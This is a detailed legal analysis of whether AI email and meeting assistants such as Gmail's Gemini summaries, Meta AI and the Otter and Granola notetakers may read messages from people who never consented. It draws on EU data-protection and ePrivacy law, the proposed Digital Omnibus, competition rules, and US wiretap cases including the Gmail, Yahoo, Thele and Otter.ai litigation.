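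Google could try to defend default-on summaries by giving up consent as its legal basis and relying on legitimate interests for both Ben and Ana. It could point out that Article 25(2) does not require every feature to be off by default. If the purpose is to summarise long threads, the software needs to read long threads and nothing else. Email providers also filter spam without asking the sender, and the summary shows Ana's words to no one new and disappears afterwards. Ben can switch summaries off, and Ana can object. Requiring her consent would end summaries for everyone, including the many senders who don't mind.

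Il Sole 24 Ore, an Italian business newspaper, published an article blaming regulatory uncertainty for delays and restrictions on AI features in Europe. On this view, users lose useful tools because companies can't be sure which legal basis will survive a challenge.

The opposing case starts with Ben's interest. The Court of Justice requires a legitimate interest to be real at the time of the processing and not hypothetical. Ben shows that he wants a summary when he presses a button, but if the software writes one unasked, the provider is guessing. Leaving the default on is weak evidence that he wants summaries, because many people who do so have never seen the setting. Google can argue that the long thread in front of Ben makes the benefit real enough, which will be true for some users.

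Necessity is the harder test for Google to meet. It already provides a button that summarises a thread on request, and in the EEA it leaves smart features off until the user turns them on. Both options give summaries to users who want them while processing fewer senders' mail. To justify an automatic default, Google would have to show that these alternatives are not reasonably as effective. Automatic summaries save the user a click, which is a small benefit to weigh against reading the mail of people who never wanted the feature.

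The argument about purpose also gives providers too much freedom. If a company may define its purpose as "email with automatic summaries", then any feature can be made necessary by including it in the purpose, and Article 25(2) has almost no effect. In 2023 the Irish regulator applied the rule on defaults when it fined TikTok €345 million, partly because children's accounts were public by default. That case involved children and exposure to anybody on the internet, so it is very different from a private summary, but it shows that a company can break the law through a default that users are free to change.

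For ordinary messages, the case against default-on summaries seems somewhat stronger than the case for them, mainly because a button for requesting summaries would work nearly as well. The case isn't overwhelming, since a regulator could reasonably decide that a brief summary on protected hardware intrudes so little that it doesn't matter whether the assistant reads messages automatically or on request. Messages about health are a problem for the provider under either setting. If the company keeps what the assistant learns about senders, the best argument for default-on summaries no longer holds.

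### Assistants that act

Regulators have begun to apply these rules to AI agents, though mostly in general terms. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces a law very similar to the GDPR, published a report on agentic AI in January 2026. The ICO treated organisations as responsible for the data their agents process, but described the report as early thinking, not formal guidance. Spain's regulator published guidance in February on the data-protection risks of agents. A company does not stop being a controller because its software chose what to read.

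Necessity is harder to establish for an agent than for a summary. Ben can say in advance which thread he wants summarized, but an agent told to "sort out my week" may search his whole archive, and nobody knows beforehand which of Ana's messages it will open. In July 2026, Meta's assistant became able to connect to email and calendars and carry out multi-step tasks. TechRepublic noted that Meta had not explained what its planned European agents would remember, or whether Meta could use their inferences for advertising or training.

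The EU's AI Act, a separate law on AI systems, does little to fill the gap. Since 2 August 2026 it has required providers to tell people when they are interacting directly with AI. That could help Ana if an agent answers her in Ben's place, but not if it only reads her email. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) found that the Act does not adequately deal with agents that carry personal data from one setting to another, such as from a friendship to a workplace. Most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Agents are not automatically high-risk, and the EU has postponed those duties until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

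### Proposed changes to the GDPR

EU lawmakers are considering a bill that would help providers by stating, in a new article, that companies can rely on legitimate interests when they use personal data for AI. The European Commission proposed the bill, which would amend several digital laws, on 19 November 2025, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*.

The EU's member governments first opposed that article. In April 2026, Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* presented their opposition as final, but on 21 October the governments, meeting as the Council of the EU, agreed to include the article. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German guide to the proposal, explains that the new Article 88 bis would cover both developing and operating an AI system. Operating a system includes generating a summary,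 so the change would affect Ana's email even if Google never trained on it.

Privacy campaigners object strongly. The Austrian group noyb, led by Max Schrems, described a leaked September draft as "digital expropriation" in *KI* (2026). It argued that companies would no longer have to weigh each case, and that the permission would extend to people who, like Ana, had never been their customers. The agreed version may leave her more protection than noyb predicted. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* ("More AI training, less data protection") that the legal basis would still be Article 6, with a right to object. If the article keeps the ordinary conditions of Article 6(1)(f), companies would still have to show necessity and a fair balance. noyb is predicting how companies and regulators would treat those conditions in practice, and a clause that names AI as an acceptable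 purpose would make refusals harder.

Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. Rudl links Germany's dissatisfaction partly to cookie rules and the lack of an impact assessment, and noyb says the German government had asked for even broader limits on people's rights to information and correction. The three countries did not necessarily vote against the position because they found it too generous to AI companies.

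A less noticed part of the bill could matter more for Ana's medical news. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that the Council backed an exception, with added safeguards, for sensitive data in the development and operation of AI systems. Depending on its final wording, the exception could remove the Article 9 problem for email assistants. The Council also wants to relax some duties to inform people in low-risk situations. If those situations included summaries, Ana would still have a right to object but would be less likely to learn that she had a reason to use it.

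Other parts of the GDPR would stay as they are. The Commission had wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, but the Council kept the existing one, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The EU's data protection authorities had warned against narrowing it. An email that names Ana or comes from her address would almost certainly have counted as personal data under either definition.

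None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and only then can it negotiate a final text with the Council and the Commission. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, found that Parliament's political groups were still far apart in early October. The Council reversed itself on the AI article within about six months, so the version it agreed in October is a poor guide to the rules companies will have to follow.

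## EU law on the confidentiality of communications

A provider could comply with the GDPR and still break an older EU law, the ePrivacy Directive, which protects private messages regardless of their content. The directive has no general exception for legitimate interests, so if it covers Ben's summaries, Google needs consent.

Article 5(1) of the European Union's *Directive 2002/58/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2002) requires member states to prohibit "listening, tapping, storage or other kinds of interception or surveillance" by anyone other than users, "without the consent of the users concerned". It exempts the technical storage needed to deliver a message and access that national law authorises, such as police wiretaps. A directive binds governments, which must write it into national law, so Ana would rely on a national statute and not on Article 5(1) itself.

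The directive defines a user as any person using a public communications service, with or without a subscription. Ana has no Google account, but she becomes a user in this sense when she sends an email.

### Whose consent counts

"The users concerned" is plural, which suggests that both Ana and Ben have to agree. Article 5(3), on access to people's devices, instead requires the consent of "the subscriber or user concerned", in the singular. But the plural is weak evidence, because Article 9 also requires the consent of "the users or subscribers" before a company uses location data, even though a phone's location usually concerns one person.

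Other evidence favours requiring consent from both sides. Under recital 23 of the directive, a business that records a call as proof of a transaction should inform the parties beforehand. *Studie der EU Kommission zur ePrivacy Richtlinie* (2015), a study for the European Commission, concluded that interception requires the consent of the user to whom the information relates, and that the subscriber's consent is not enough. An employer who pays for an account therefore can't consent for the person using it.

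Google could not assume that Ana agrees, either. In 2010 the Commission took the United Kingdom to court, partly because British law allowed interception by anyone with "reasonable grounds for believing" that people had consented. The dispute began with Phorm, an advertising system that copied the traffic between people and the websites they visited. The Commission dropped the case in 2012 after the British government announced changes to the law.

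The closest official guidance on scanning email is the Article 29 Working Party's *Avis 2/2006 du groupe 29 sur les problèmes de protection* (2006). The Working Party, a group of European data protection regulators that the EDPB replaced in 2018, accepted that providers could scan for viruses and spam without users' consent, because Article 4 of the directive requires them to keep their services secure. Scanning for other predetermined content, even illegal content, required users' consent or a specific law. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *European Data Protection Watch Dog Outlaws E-Mail Content Screening* (2006), noted that this requirement applied even if no human was involved.

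The French text of the opinion requires the consent of the "utilisateurs concernés" (users concerned), as the French directive does. The English text, which the Canadian law professor Michael Geist quoted in *EU Data Protection Working Party on Email Screening* (2006), refers to "the users of the services", which could mean only the provider's own customers. The opinion can therefore be read as requiring consent from those customers alone or also from the people they communicate with.

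The opinion also cites *A. v. France* (1993), in which the European Court of Human Rights held that recording a phone call with one party's consent interfered with the other party's right to respect for her correspondence. The police had helped make that recording, so the case is a better guide to what governments may do than to what software companies may do.

The regulators were firmer about DidTheyReadIt, a product that let the sender of an email secretly find out whether the recipient had opened it, when, and how many times. They held that only the recipient's unambiguous consent could justify this. The sender had chosen the software and the recipient had not, the reverse of Ana's situation. However, they based that conclusion on general data protection law, so it does not settle what Article 5(1) means.

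The opinion mentions that providers already scanned mail to search its text, flag urgent messages and send automatic replies. AI assistants now do similar things, but the regulators analysed only scanning for viruses, spam and predetermined content.

The Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 01/2017 on the Proposed Regulation for the ePrivacy Regulation (2002/58/EC)* (2017) commented on a planned replacement for the ePrivacy Directive. It started from the principle that nobody should process a message without the consent of both sender and recipient. It then asked lawmakers to exempt services that a user explicitly requests for personal use or individual work, such as virtual assistants, search and translation. The requesting user's consent would be enough for these services, but the provider could not use the messages for anything else. Profiling, analytics and advertising would need everyone's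 consent, and sending an email to someone who had accepted a provider's terms would not count as the sender's consent.

Where Article 5(1) applies, the better reading is that both people must consent. However, the regulators' opinions do not bind courts, and the 2017 opinion was advice on a draft law. Without an exemption, this reading could also make even an ordinary search of one's own mailbox unlawful, because the provider would need every sender's permission to process the messages. A court could avoid that result by deciding that Article 5(1) does not cover mail that has already arrived.

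### From phone networks to WhatsApp

Before December 2020, Google could argue that the directive did not cover Gmail. The directive takes its definition of a communications service from telecoms law, which then required a service to consist mainly of carrying signals. The 2015 study for the European Commission treated internet calls that did not use phone numbers as outside the definition. It also described webmail as being treated differently from traditional services despite working much like them. In 2019 the Court of Justice held that Gmail was not a communications service under that definition, because it did not consist mainly of carrying signals.

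The European Electronic Communications Code, adopted in 2018, expanded the definition of an electronic communications service to include services that let people exchange messages with recipients they choose, whether or not those services use phone numbers. When the Code took effect on 21 December 2020, the ePrivacy Directive's references to the old telecoms law became references to the Code. Gmail, WhatsApp and iMessage therefore came under Article 5(1) of the directive without any change to the article's wording.

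The directive appears to have applied to services such as WhatsApp since December 2020. In 2021 the EU temporarily allowed messaging companies to keep scanning for child sexual abuse material. Digital Policy Alert's *Council adopted its position at first reading to extend Regulation 2021/1232* (2026) describes this measure as an exception from Articles 5(1) and 6(1), which the companies would not need if those rules did not apply to them. Knodel and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it was "less clear" whether the directive applied to such services. That was a fair description of the law before December 2020, but it is hard to reconcile with the exemption, which they also mention. In July 2026 the Council backed reinstating the exemption until 3 April 2028.

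The exemption also weakens the argument that reading by software alone can't breach confidentiality. Much of the scanning it permits is automatic, yet lawmakers thought companies needed special permission for it.

### Reading a message after it arrives

Whether summarizing a thread counts as interception depends partly on when a message's transmission ends. Under recital 27 of the directive, an email's transmission ends when the addressee collects it, typically from a provider's server. The recital concerns when providers must erase traffic data, such as records of who wrote to whom, but the same endpoint could apply to content.

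The 2015 study listed Belgium, Germany and eleven other states as protecting the content of communications only in transit, while Austria, Hungary and Latvia protected it more broadly. Under the narrower approach, summarising an email that Ben has already opened is not interception, so only the GDPR protects Ana.

Webmail does not fit this division well. In 2002 people often downloaded their mail and removed it from the server, but a Gmail message stays on Google's servers before and after Ben reads it. If he opens a thread with twenty old messages and a new one from Ana, he collected the old ones days ago, but Gemini may process the new one before he has read any of it. AI Inbox can rank her message before he opens it, and a ChatGPT task can start as soon as the message arrives. If the law protects messages only in transit, these features are harder to defend than one Ben starts himself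 after reading the message.

Germany's position is also less clear than the study's list suggests, which matters to Ben in Berlin. In 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court held that the secrecy of telecommunications protects email stored on a provider's server, including messages the recipient has read. The case concerned a criminal investigation in which investigators seized the email of someone who was not a suspect. But the court relied partly on the fact that the provider could still access the messages, as Google can.

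The EDPB's *Statement 03/2021 on the ePrivacy Regulation* (2021) also supports protecting stored messages, calling for confidentiality "at rest and in transit, from the sender to the receiver". The words "to the receiver" could mean that protection stops once Ben has the message, and the statement does not specify whose consent a provider needs. The Article 29 Working Party had earlier pointed out that human rights law protects letters even after delivery, citing another case about a search by the authorities.

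Google could also argue that Gemini is only Ben's tool. Article 5(1) restricts people "other than users", and Ben can read his own mail or let a secretary read it. If Gemini works for him as a secretary would, it arguably does not count as an outsider. This argument is fairly strong if Ben asks for a summary and Google keeps nothing. Those conditions are close to the ones regulators wanted for their exemption in 2017.

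The argument is much weaker for a default-on assistant. If Google turned the assistant on and Ben never noticed, it is hard to claim that it was following his instructions. Article 5(1) does not mention defaults, but a default can determine whether the assistant is reading for Ben or for Google. If Google also uses what it learns to improve its products, it is reading at least partly for itself.

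The 2015 study found no member state whose law explicitly covered automated processing in breach of confidentiality, and Sweden required a person to be involved for a breach to occur. The study recommended adding a recital to confirm that automated intrusions count as breaches, but lawmakers have not added one.

### A phone, a mail server and a plug-in

Article 5(3), best known for cookie banners, also covers messages stored on a phone or computer. Accessing information on a user's device requires that user's consent, unless the access is strictly necessary for an online service the user explicitly requested. Recital 24 treats the device and everything stored on it as part of its user's private sphere, so Ana's messages on Ben's Mac are part of Ben's private sphere.

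The rules therefore apply differently depending on where the assistant runs.

| Where the assistant reads | Interception, Article 5(1) | Device access, Article 5(3) | Consent probably needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| On Ben's phone, with nothing sent out | Probably does not apply | Doubtful | Ben's at most |
| On the mail provider's servers | Disputed, especially before Ben reads the message | Largely irrelevant | Ben's, and Ana's if the reading is interception |
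| Through an outside plug-in that sends text to its maker | Disputed, but the messages have already arrived | Applies | Ben's, and Ana's only if the law protects delivered messages |

When a phone summarises a notification and keeps the result on the device, no outsider has read anything, so there is little for Article 5(1) to prohibit. The phone's maker has probably not "gained access" to the information either, since it never receives it. If a court decided that it had, the maker would find it hard to argue that Ben had explicitly requested a summary that was on by default.

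Gmail's summaries are the clearest case for applying Article 5(1), because Google carries the message and then runs further software on it. The 2006 opinion justified spam filters as a way to keep the service working. Email works without summaries, so Google can't justify them on the same ground.

To use the ChatGPT plug-in for Apple's Messages, Ben has to install it and grant it Full Disk Access. That probably satisfies Article 5(3) if OpenAI has told him clearly what the plug-in does. It does not give OpenAI Ana's consent, but OpenAI may not need her consent, because OpenAI did not carry her message and the plug-in reads the message after delivery.

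Oddly, Ana may therefore have less protection when her words go to a company that had nothing to do with the conversation than when they stay with one that already stored them. When lawmakers were debating new rules, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2017), which oversees the EU's own institutions, warned that extra protection for messages would be pointless if companies could get around it by passing the data to third parties. The 2015 study similarly suggested that phone apps reading text messages could be disproportionate even when the phone's owner had consented.

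### The regulation that never passed

In January 2017 the Commission proposed an ePrivacy Regulation to replace the directive and apply directly across the EU. Its recital 15, which the MEP Pál Csáky reproduces in *55 Amendments of Pál CSÁKY related to 2017/0003(COD)*, would have prohibited interference with messages, expressly including automated processing, "without the consent of all the communicating parties".

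The proposal's articles were less strict. A provider could process the content of messages to supply a specific service if "the end-user or end-users concerned" agreed, which left open the old question of whether one user's consent was enough. For other purposes, the provider needed the consent of all the users concerned. The exemption the regulators wanted would have made clear that Ben alone could approve an assistant he had asked for.

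The member governments then narrowed the proposal. A paper from the presidency of the Council of the EU (2017) limited the proposal's rules on content to data "in transmission", leaving stored mail to the GDPR. The governments did not agree on a position for negotiations with Parliament until February 2021, as announced in the Council of the EU's *Confidentiality of electronic communications* (2021). Under that position, one user's consent would have been enough for a service requested for purely individual use, as long as the service did not harm another person's fundamental rights and interests. Other purposes would still have required everyone's consent.

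These rules would have made Ben's position much clearer. He could have asked for a summary without Ana's permission, unless the summary harmed her rights. If the rules covered her message, Google would have needed her consent to train a general model on it. Lawyers could still have argued over whether a user "requests" a feature that was already on when he opened his account.

The negotiations stalled, and in February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement and considered the text outdated. Nothing has taken its place, so the 2002 directive, last amended in 2009, still applies in late 2026.

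The Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR, would also change parts of the directive. According to the law firm Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, the Commission's version would repeal Article 4 and create an exception to Article 5(3). It would leave Article 5(1) as it is. Repealing Article 4 would remove the security duty that regulators relied on in 2006 to justify spam filtering. Providers would need a different justification for spam filters, but the filters would be unlikely to become illegal because other laws impose similar duties.

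Much of the argument over this part of the bill has been about cookies and devices. In *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), published in March, the digital-rights network EDRi welcomed several Council changes but listed access to devices as unresolved. PPC Land's *EU Council drops cookie signal after Google lobbying* (2026) reports that in June the Council removed a browser signal intended to replace cookie banners. Even if the bill passes, it may not settle whether Ben's provider needs Ana's consent.

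### Competition law and the default assistant

Competition rules also affect which assistants people have and how companies get permission to use people's data. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) regulates "gatekeepers", very large technology companies that the European Commission has designated because businesses depend on them to reach customers. Under Article 5(2), a gatekeeper needs a user's consent before it combines personal data from a designated service with data from its other services. The EDPB and Commission's draft *Guidelines on the interplay between the DMA and the GDPR* (October 2025) explain that this consent must meet the GDPR's standard. Users who refuse must get a less personalised but equivalent service.

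Google Search is a designated service, but Gmail is not, because the Commission accepted in 2023 that Gmail was not an important gateway for businesses, despite its size. Google would still normally need Ben's consent to combine data from his mailbox with his Search data. If he refused, Google could ask again for the same purpose only once a year. That would limit the repeated prompts that can turn an opt-in feature into one that most people use.

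Article 5(2) does not require Ana's consent, so it protects her only if Ben refuses. It also doesn't cover everything an assistant does. The draft guidelines discuss cases where a gatekeeper may not need consent to share data between services it provides together or in support of each other. A provider could argue that its assistant and mailbox are such services.

The DMA also gives people a right to transfer their data from a designated service, such as WhatsApp, to a company they authorise. That data can include information about other people, so more companies could receive third parties' data. The draft guidelines include a section on this problem.

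In Italy, the competition authority has challenged the placement of an assistant. In July 2025 it opened an investigation into whether Meta had abused a dominant position by pre-installing Meta AI in WhatsApp. Davies (2025), in *Innovation or Infringement?*, analysed the case as possible "tying", where a company makes one product available only together with another. To prove tying, the authority must show that:

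- WhatsApp and Meta AI are distinct products
- Meta is dominant in the market for WhatsApp
- customers can't get WhatsApp without Meta AI
- the arrangement could shut out competitors.

Davies considers the first condition met, since people pay for separate assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Users cannot remove the button, which supports the third condition, although Meta can reply that nobody has to press it. If the authority forced Meta to make the button optional, fewer people might paste their friends' messages into the chatbot. But the case concerns harm to competitors and to WhatsApp users' choices, and Meta could win or lose it without anyone deciding whether those friends had consented.

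The European Commission's 2026 order about WhatsApp concerns whether rival AI assistants can reach people through the app, and does not deal with third-party consent. More competition could give Ben a better choice of assistants, but it would also give him more companies he could forward Ana's messages to.

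## US wiretap law and lawsuits by non-users

The United States has no federal counterpart to the GDPR, so people who object to a company reading the emails they send to its customers have mostly sued under wiretap laws. Legislators wrote these laws to stop people tapping telephone lines. How far they protect Ana depends on whether they require consent from only one person in the conversation or from everyone.

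### One party's consent or everyone's

The federal Wiretap Act, which Congress extended to email in 1986 through the Electronic Communications Privacy Act (ECPA), generally prohibits intercepting a message unless one party has agreed beforehand. California's 1967 Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA) requires the consent of all parties. Florida, Maryland and Pennsylvania have similar rules. Illinois, where Ben lives, has a similar rule for secret interceptions.

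If an assistant's reading counts as interception, the two laws give these results:

| Who has agreed | Federal law | California law |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | Allowed | Allowed |
| Ben only | Usually allowed | Not allowed |
| Neither | Not allowed | Not allowed |

Ben's consent therefore removes Ana's federal protection, but not her protection under CIPA. Federal law treats his consent as enough if he switched the assistant on himself after a clear explanation. But if Google switched it on and he never noticed, nobody has consented, and Ana may have a federal claim. So a default-on setting is riskier for a provider under federal law, although requiring users to accept a plain notice would remove most of the added risk.

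### The Gmail advertising cases

In 2010, email users began suing Google for scanning messages to target adverts. Some had Gmail accounts, and others had only exchanged email with people who did. They alleged that Google also used the messages to build profiles of people. In *In re Google Inc. Gmail Litigation* (2013), Judge Lucy Koh of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on Google's motion to dismiss seven combined lawsuits. At that stage, she had to assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations were true and decide only whether they described a violation of the law.

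Google argued that it scanned mail in the ordinary course of its business, which the Wiretap Act exempts. Koh held that the exemption covers only interceptions that help deliver a message or are incidental to delivering it. Google warned that this reading would threaten spam filters and mailbox search. She answered that some of these features may be part of providing email, and a company can ask for consent to the rest. By her reasoning, a provider that intercepted messages to write AI summaries would probably need somebody's consent.

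Google also argued that everyone had consented. Its users had accepted its terms of service, but Koh found that the terms did not tell them Google would intercept their email to target adverts or build profiles. One clause let Google screen content, but it seemed to concern objectionable material, and consenting to one use of a message does not mean consenting to another.

The non-users had not accepted any terms, but Google said they had implicitly consented because everyone who uses email understands that computers process it. The cases it cited showed only that a sender accepts that the recipient may keep a record of the message, and none involved another company reading it. Koh rejected the argument, writing that it "would eviscerate the rule against interception".

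Section 631 of CIPA covers reading a message in transit, and Koh predicted that California's Supreme Court would apply it to email, a question no binding decision had settled. But she dismissed, with permission to amend, the claim under section 632, which covers recording or eavesdropping on "confidential" communications, because the recipient of an email can so easily forward it. The argument that Ben could have shared Ana's message anyway therefore succeeded under section 632, but Koh treated it as separate from consent. A sender may expect a friend to pass a message on without having authorised a company to intercept it.

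Koh also found that Google's conduct had enough connection to California for people in other states to invoke CIPA, though she postponed the final choice between state laws. Ana might therefore be able to sue under CIPA without living in California.

In March 2014 the non-users lost the ability to sue together when Koh's second order in the *Gmail Litigation* (2014) refused to certify any of the proposed classes. A class action for damages requires common questions to outweigh individual ones. Consent can be implied if the circumstances show that a person knew about the interception, as the law firm Taft explains in *Gmail Data Privacy Class Done In By Predominance*. Google had described its scanning on help pages, in blog posts, behind a "Why this ad?" link in Gmail, and in one sentence of a securities filing more than a hundred pages long, so some non-users might have known about it and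 others not. Koh concluded that "individualized questions regarding implied consent will overwhelm any common issues", as quoted by Courthouse News.

The two rulings are consistent. Sending an email to a Gmail user is not consent, but sending one while knowing that Google will scan it might be. The second ruling was still nearly as bad as losing for non-users. CIPA allows $5,000 for each violation without proof of financial loss, which is a serious threat to a company when millions of people claim it together but gives one person little reason to sue Google alone. Under the same reasoning, the more a provider and the press say about an assistant, the easier it is for the provider to argue that some senders knew about it, even if most did not and none could turn it off.

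The plaintiffs asked to appeal the denial of class certification immediately, and Google opposed the request (Grande, 2014, *Google Wants 9th Circ. To Pass On Gmail Class Cert. Denial*). The appeals court declined to hear the appeal, and the case ended that year without a decision on whether the scanning was lawful. A Massachusetts state court also refused to certify a class in *Marquis v. Google*.

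### Yahoo, Matera and the end of scanning for adverts

*In re Yahoo Mail Litigation* was a parallel case in which people without Yahoo accounts objected to the company scanning emails they had exchanged with its users. Koh dismissed the federal wiretap claim in 2014 because the consent of one party was enough, and Yahoo's terms told its users much more plainly that it scanned their incoming and outgoing mail. The section 631 claim survived because the non-users had not agreed to the scanning. She later certified a class that sought a change in Yahoo's behaviour instead of damages, since that kind of class does not have to show that common questions predominate. Yahoo settled in 2016 by agreeing to analyse mail for advertising only after it had reached the recipient's inbox.

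Daniel Matera, who had no Gmail account, sued Google in 2015 over the same kind of scanning as in the earlier Gmail case. Koh refused to dismiss his claims on the merits in *Matera v. Google* (2016), and a month later she mostly rejected Google's challenge to his right to sue. The two sides then agreed on a settlement much like Yahoo's. Koh turned it down in March 2017, partly because the proposed notice did not clearly explain to non-users what Google had been doing with their email.

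That June, Google announced that it would stop scanning personal Gmail accounts to personalise adverts. In a revised settlement, which Koh approved in early 2018, Google agreed not to scan emails for advertising for three years. The plaintiffs' lawyers received about $2.2 million, and the non-users they represented received no money.

Koh decided only that non-users had a claim worth hearing. No court found that Google had broken the law by scanning their mail to target adverts. The settlement covered only advertising, and Google continued to process messages to filter spam and suggest replies. Neither the settlement nor Koh's rulings prevent a provider from arguing that an assistant may read a non-user's email.

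The Yahoo settlement also suggests a way around wiretap law. The Wiretap Act protects messages in transit but not in storage, so a company can reduce its legal risk by waiting until a message arrives before processing it. If Gmail writes a summary only when Ben opens the thread, Google has a defence that did not apply to the scanning alleged in 2013. An assistant that processes mail before it reaches the inbox is easier to challenge. EU law is similarly unclear about when transmission ends, but US courts have more often treated delivery as the dividing line.

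### Thele v. Google

Google's own users brought the lawsuit that most directly concerns default-on assistants. Thomas Thele sued on 11 November 2025, alleging that around 10 October Google had switched on smart features, and with them Gemini, for every Gmail, Chat and Meet account. According to National Law Review's *SILENT SWITCH?* (2025), the complaint quotes the setting's text, which was still worded as an opt-in: "When you turn this setting on, you agree".

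The proposed class contained only US residents with Google accounts, so Ana would not have benefited even if Thele had won. The claim also relied on section 632 of CIPA, and Koh had found that this section did not protect ordinary email. Section 632 would fit spoken conversations in Meet better.

Judge Noel Wise dismissed the case on 7 July 2026 without deciding whether Google could lawfully turn the setting on. She ruled that Thele and a second plaintiff lacked standing, the right to bring a case in federal court, which requires a concrete injury. They had listed kinds of sensitive information that Gemini could have reached, but had not alleged that it had affected their own data. Reuters' *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026) gives Wise's examples of effects they had not alleged, such as targeted adverts, personalised suggestions or other changes in their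 services. Wen, writing on the legal blog *Inside Class Actions*, considers the principle that plaintiffs must say what an AI tool did, and not only what it could do, potentially broad.

Koh had applied a more generous rule in 2013, treating an alleged wiretap violation as enough injury in itself. The Supreme Court has since made standing harder to establish, ruling in 2016 and 2021 that a company can break a law without causing anyone the concrete harm that federal courts require.

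Wise gave the plaintiffs 21 days to amend their complaint. MLex's *Gmail users files amended US claims against Google over Gemini integration* (2026) reported on 18 August that they had filed a new version, again accusing Google of secretly turning Gemini on by default to scan emails, messages and video chats.

Ana would find the standing rule even harder to satisfy. A Gmail user can screenshot the summary above a thread, but anything Gemini writes about Ana's email appears on Ben's screen, so she can't observe the suggestions or changes in service that Wise looked for. Google's records might show what Gemini had read, but plaintiffs usually get a company's records only after their case survives a motion to dismiss. Ben could send her a summary that mentions her medical test. That might be enough for Ana's own case, but most people who write to Gmail users have no reason to ask for a summary.

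However, Wise's reason for refusing a court order against Google would help Ana. Wise held that the plaintiffs could remove any future risk by disabling the feature, but Ana can't disable Ben's assistant. If a non-user could show that Gemini had read her mail and would probably do so again, she would have a better argument for such an order than a user would. Google could reply that Ana is free to stop writing to Ben, though that is a lot to ask of her.

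A non-user might also avoid the federal rule by suing in a California state court, since CIPA does not require actual damages. One recent plaintiff sued SoundHound AI in state court, alleging that its software had secretly answered and transcribed her calls to restaurants. She relied on a section of CIPA about cellular and cordless calls that applies whether or not a conversation is confidential (Saladrigas, Farley and Lewis, *The Wave Continues to Build*, 2026).

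### Meeting notetakers

Non-users have had more success against AI notetakers, which transcribe and summarise online meetings. Justin Brewer sued Otter.ai in August 2025, alleging that it recorded a confidential conversation without his permission. According to LAist, he claims that Otter does not ask everyone in a meeting for permission by default, or tell them that it uses recordings to improve its AI. The court later combined his case with three others.

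Otter's privacy policy leaves its customers to get consent from "co-workers, friends or other third parties", according to ZwillGen's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026). The plaintiffs argue that few people in a meeting ever see that policy. If the customer does not ask them either, nobody obtains their consent.

In August 2026 Judge Eumi Lee let the main claims against Otter.ai go ahead. MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026) reports that she found a plausible injury in the recording, transcription and retention of private conversations without consent. Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026) reports that she dismissed the computer-hacking claims and that some plaintiffs had failed to show a reasonable expectation of privacy. Lee ruled only on whether the allegations were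 sufficient, so Otter can still win.

Lee and Wise sit in the same federal district and ruled about five weeks apart. The facts probably explain most of the difference between their rulings. A notetaker makes a new record of a whole meeting, while Thele could not identify which of his messages, if any, Gemini had read. Otter's notetaker also joins as a visible participant, so a non-user can see that it is there.

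Granola, a competing notetaker, does not appear in the meeting. It captures sound from its user's computer, and the company advertised on its website that "Other people in the room won't know it's there." On 30 July 2026 a Florida woman who had never used Granola sued the company, alleging that it had captured her conversations through another participant's software. According to Saladrigas and colleagues, she says this happened on Microsoft Teams "and/or" Zoom, which suggests that it can be hard for a non-user to establish even which platform the software recorded.

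Her complaint also concerns defaults. Granola can warn other participants by posting a notice in the meeting chat or adding a watermark to the user's video, but both options are off by default, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *AI Note-Taking Tools, Silent Recording, and the Consent Problem* (2026). Training on anonymised data, which benefits the company, is on by default for free and business plans.

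The federal claims against both companies have an obvious weakness, because the person who turned on the notetaker presumably consented to it. The plaintiffs rely on an exception in the Wiretap Act under which one party's consent does not count if the interceptor's purpose was to commit a crime or a tort (a civil wrong). According to Morrison Foerster's *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A*, the plaintiffs suing Otter say its purpose was to take people's conversations and use them to train its models. Barnes & Thornburg doubted that a similar argument would work against Granola, because the appeals court that covers California requires a wrongful purpose beyond the interception itself. Lee allowed the federal claim against Otter to continue, so the argument survived an early challenge in that case.

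### A participant's tool or a separate listener

Otter's main defence resembles the argument that Gemini merely does for Ben what a secretary could do. It says that it provides a service at the direction of the account holder. Under section 631 of CIPA, a participant cannot eavesdrop on her own conversation, so a company may escape liability if its software is only her tool, much as the maker of a tape recorder would. (Section 632 is stricter, and requires even a participant to get everyone's consent before recording a confidential conversation.)

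Courts in California have used two tests to tell a tool from an eavesdropper. Under the "extension" test, a company that only processes a conversation for its customer counts as part of the customer. Under the "capability" test, it counts as an outsider if it can use the conversation for its own purposes. Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025) reports that Judge Susan Illston chose the capability test in a case against ConverseNow, whose software took a woman's telephone order at Domino's. ConverseNow had advertised on its website a "self-learning system" that processed millions of conversations a month. Wilson Sonsini's *U.S. Federal Court Allows CIPA Class Action Against AI Customer Service Provider* (2025) explains that Illston relied on such statements when she decided that the company might be more than an extension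 of the restaurant.

Judges also disagree about whether being able to use the data is enough or the company must have actually used it. Holland & Knight (2026) report that a court chose "mere capability" in a case about Invoca, which analyses business calls, though the plaintiffs also alleged actual use. In Otter's case, Lee did not have to rely on capability alone. She found that the complaint plausibly alleged that Otter kept conversations and used them for its own commercial purposes, including training (Baird Holm, *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal*, 2026).

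The distinction seems sensible for non-users, who lose much less when a company discards their words than when it keeps them to improve a product. A test based on capability is easier for a plaintiff to meet, because an outsider can read a company's terms but not inspect its servers. It may also penalise a company that could use the data but chooses not to.

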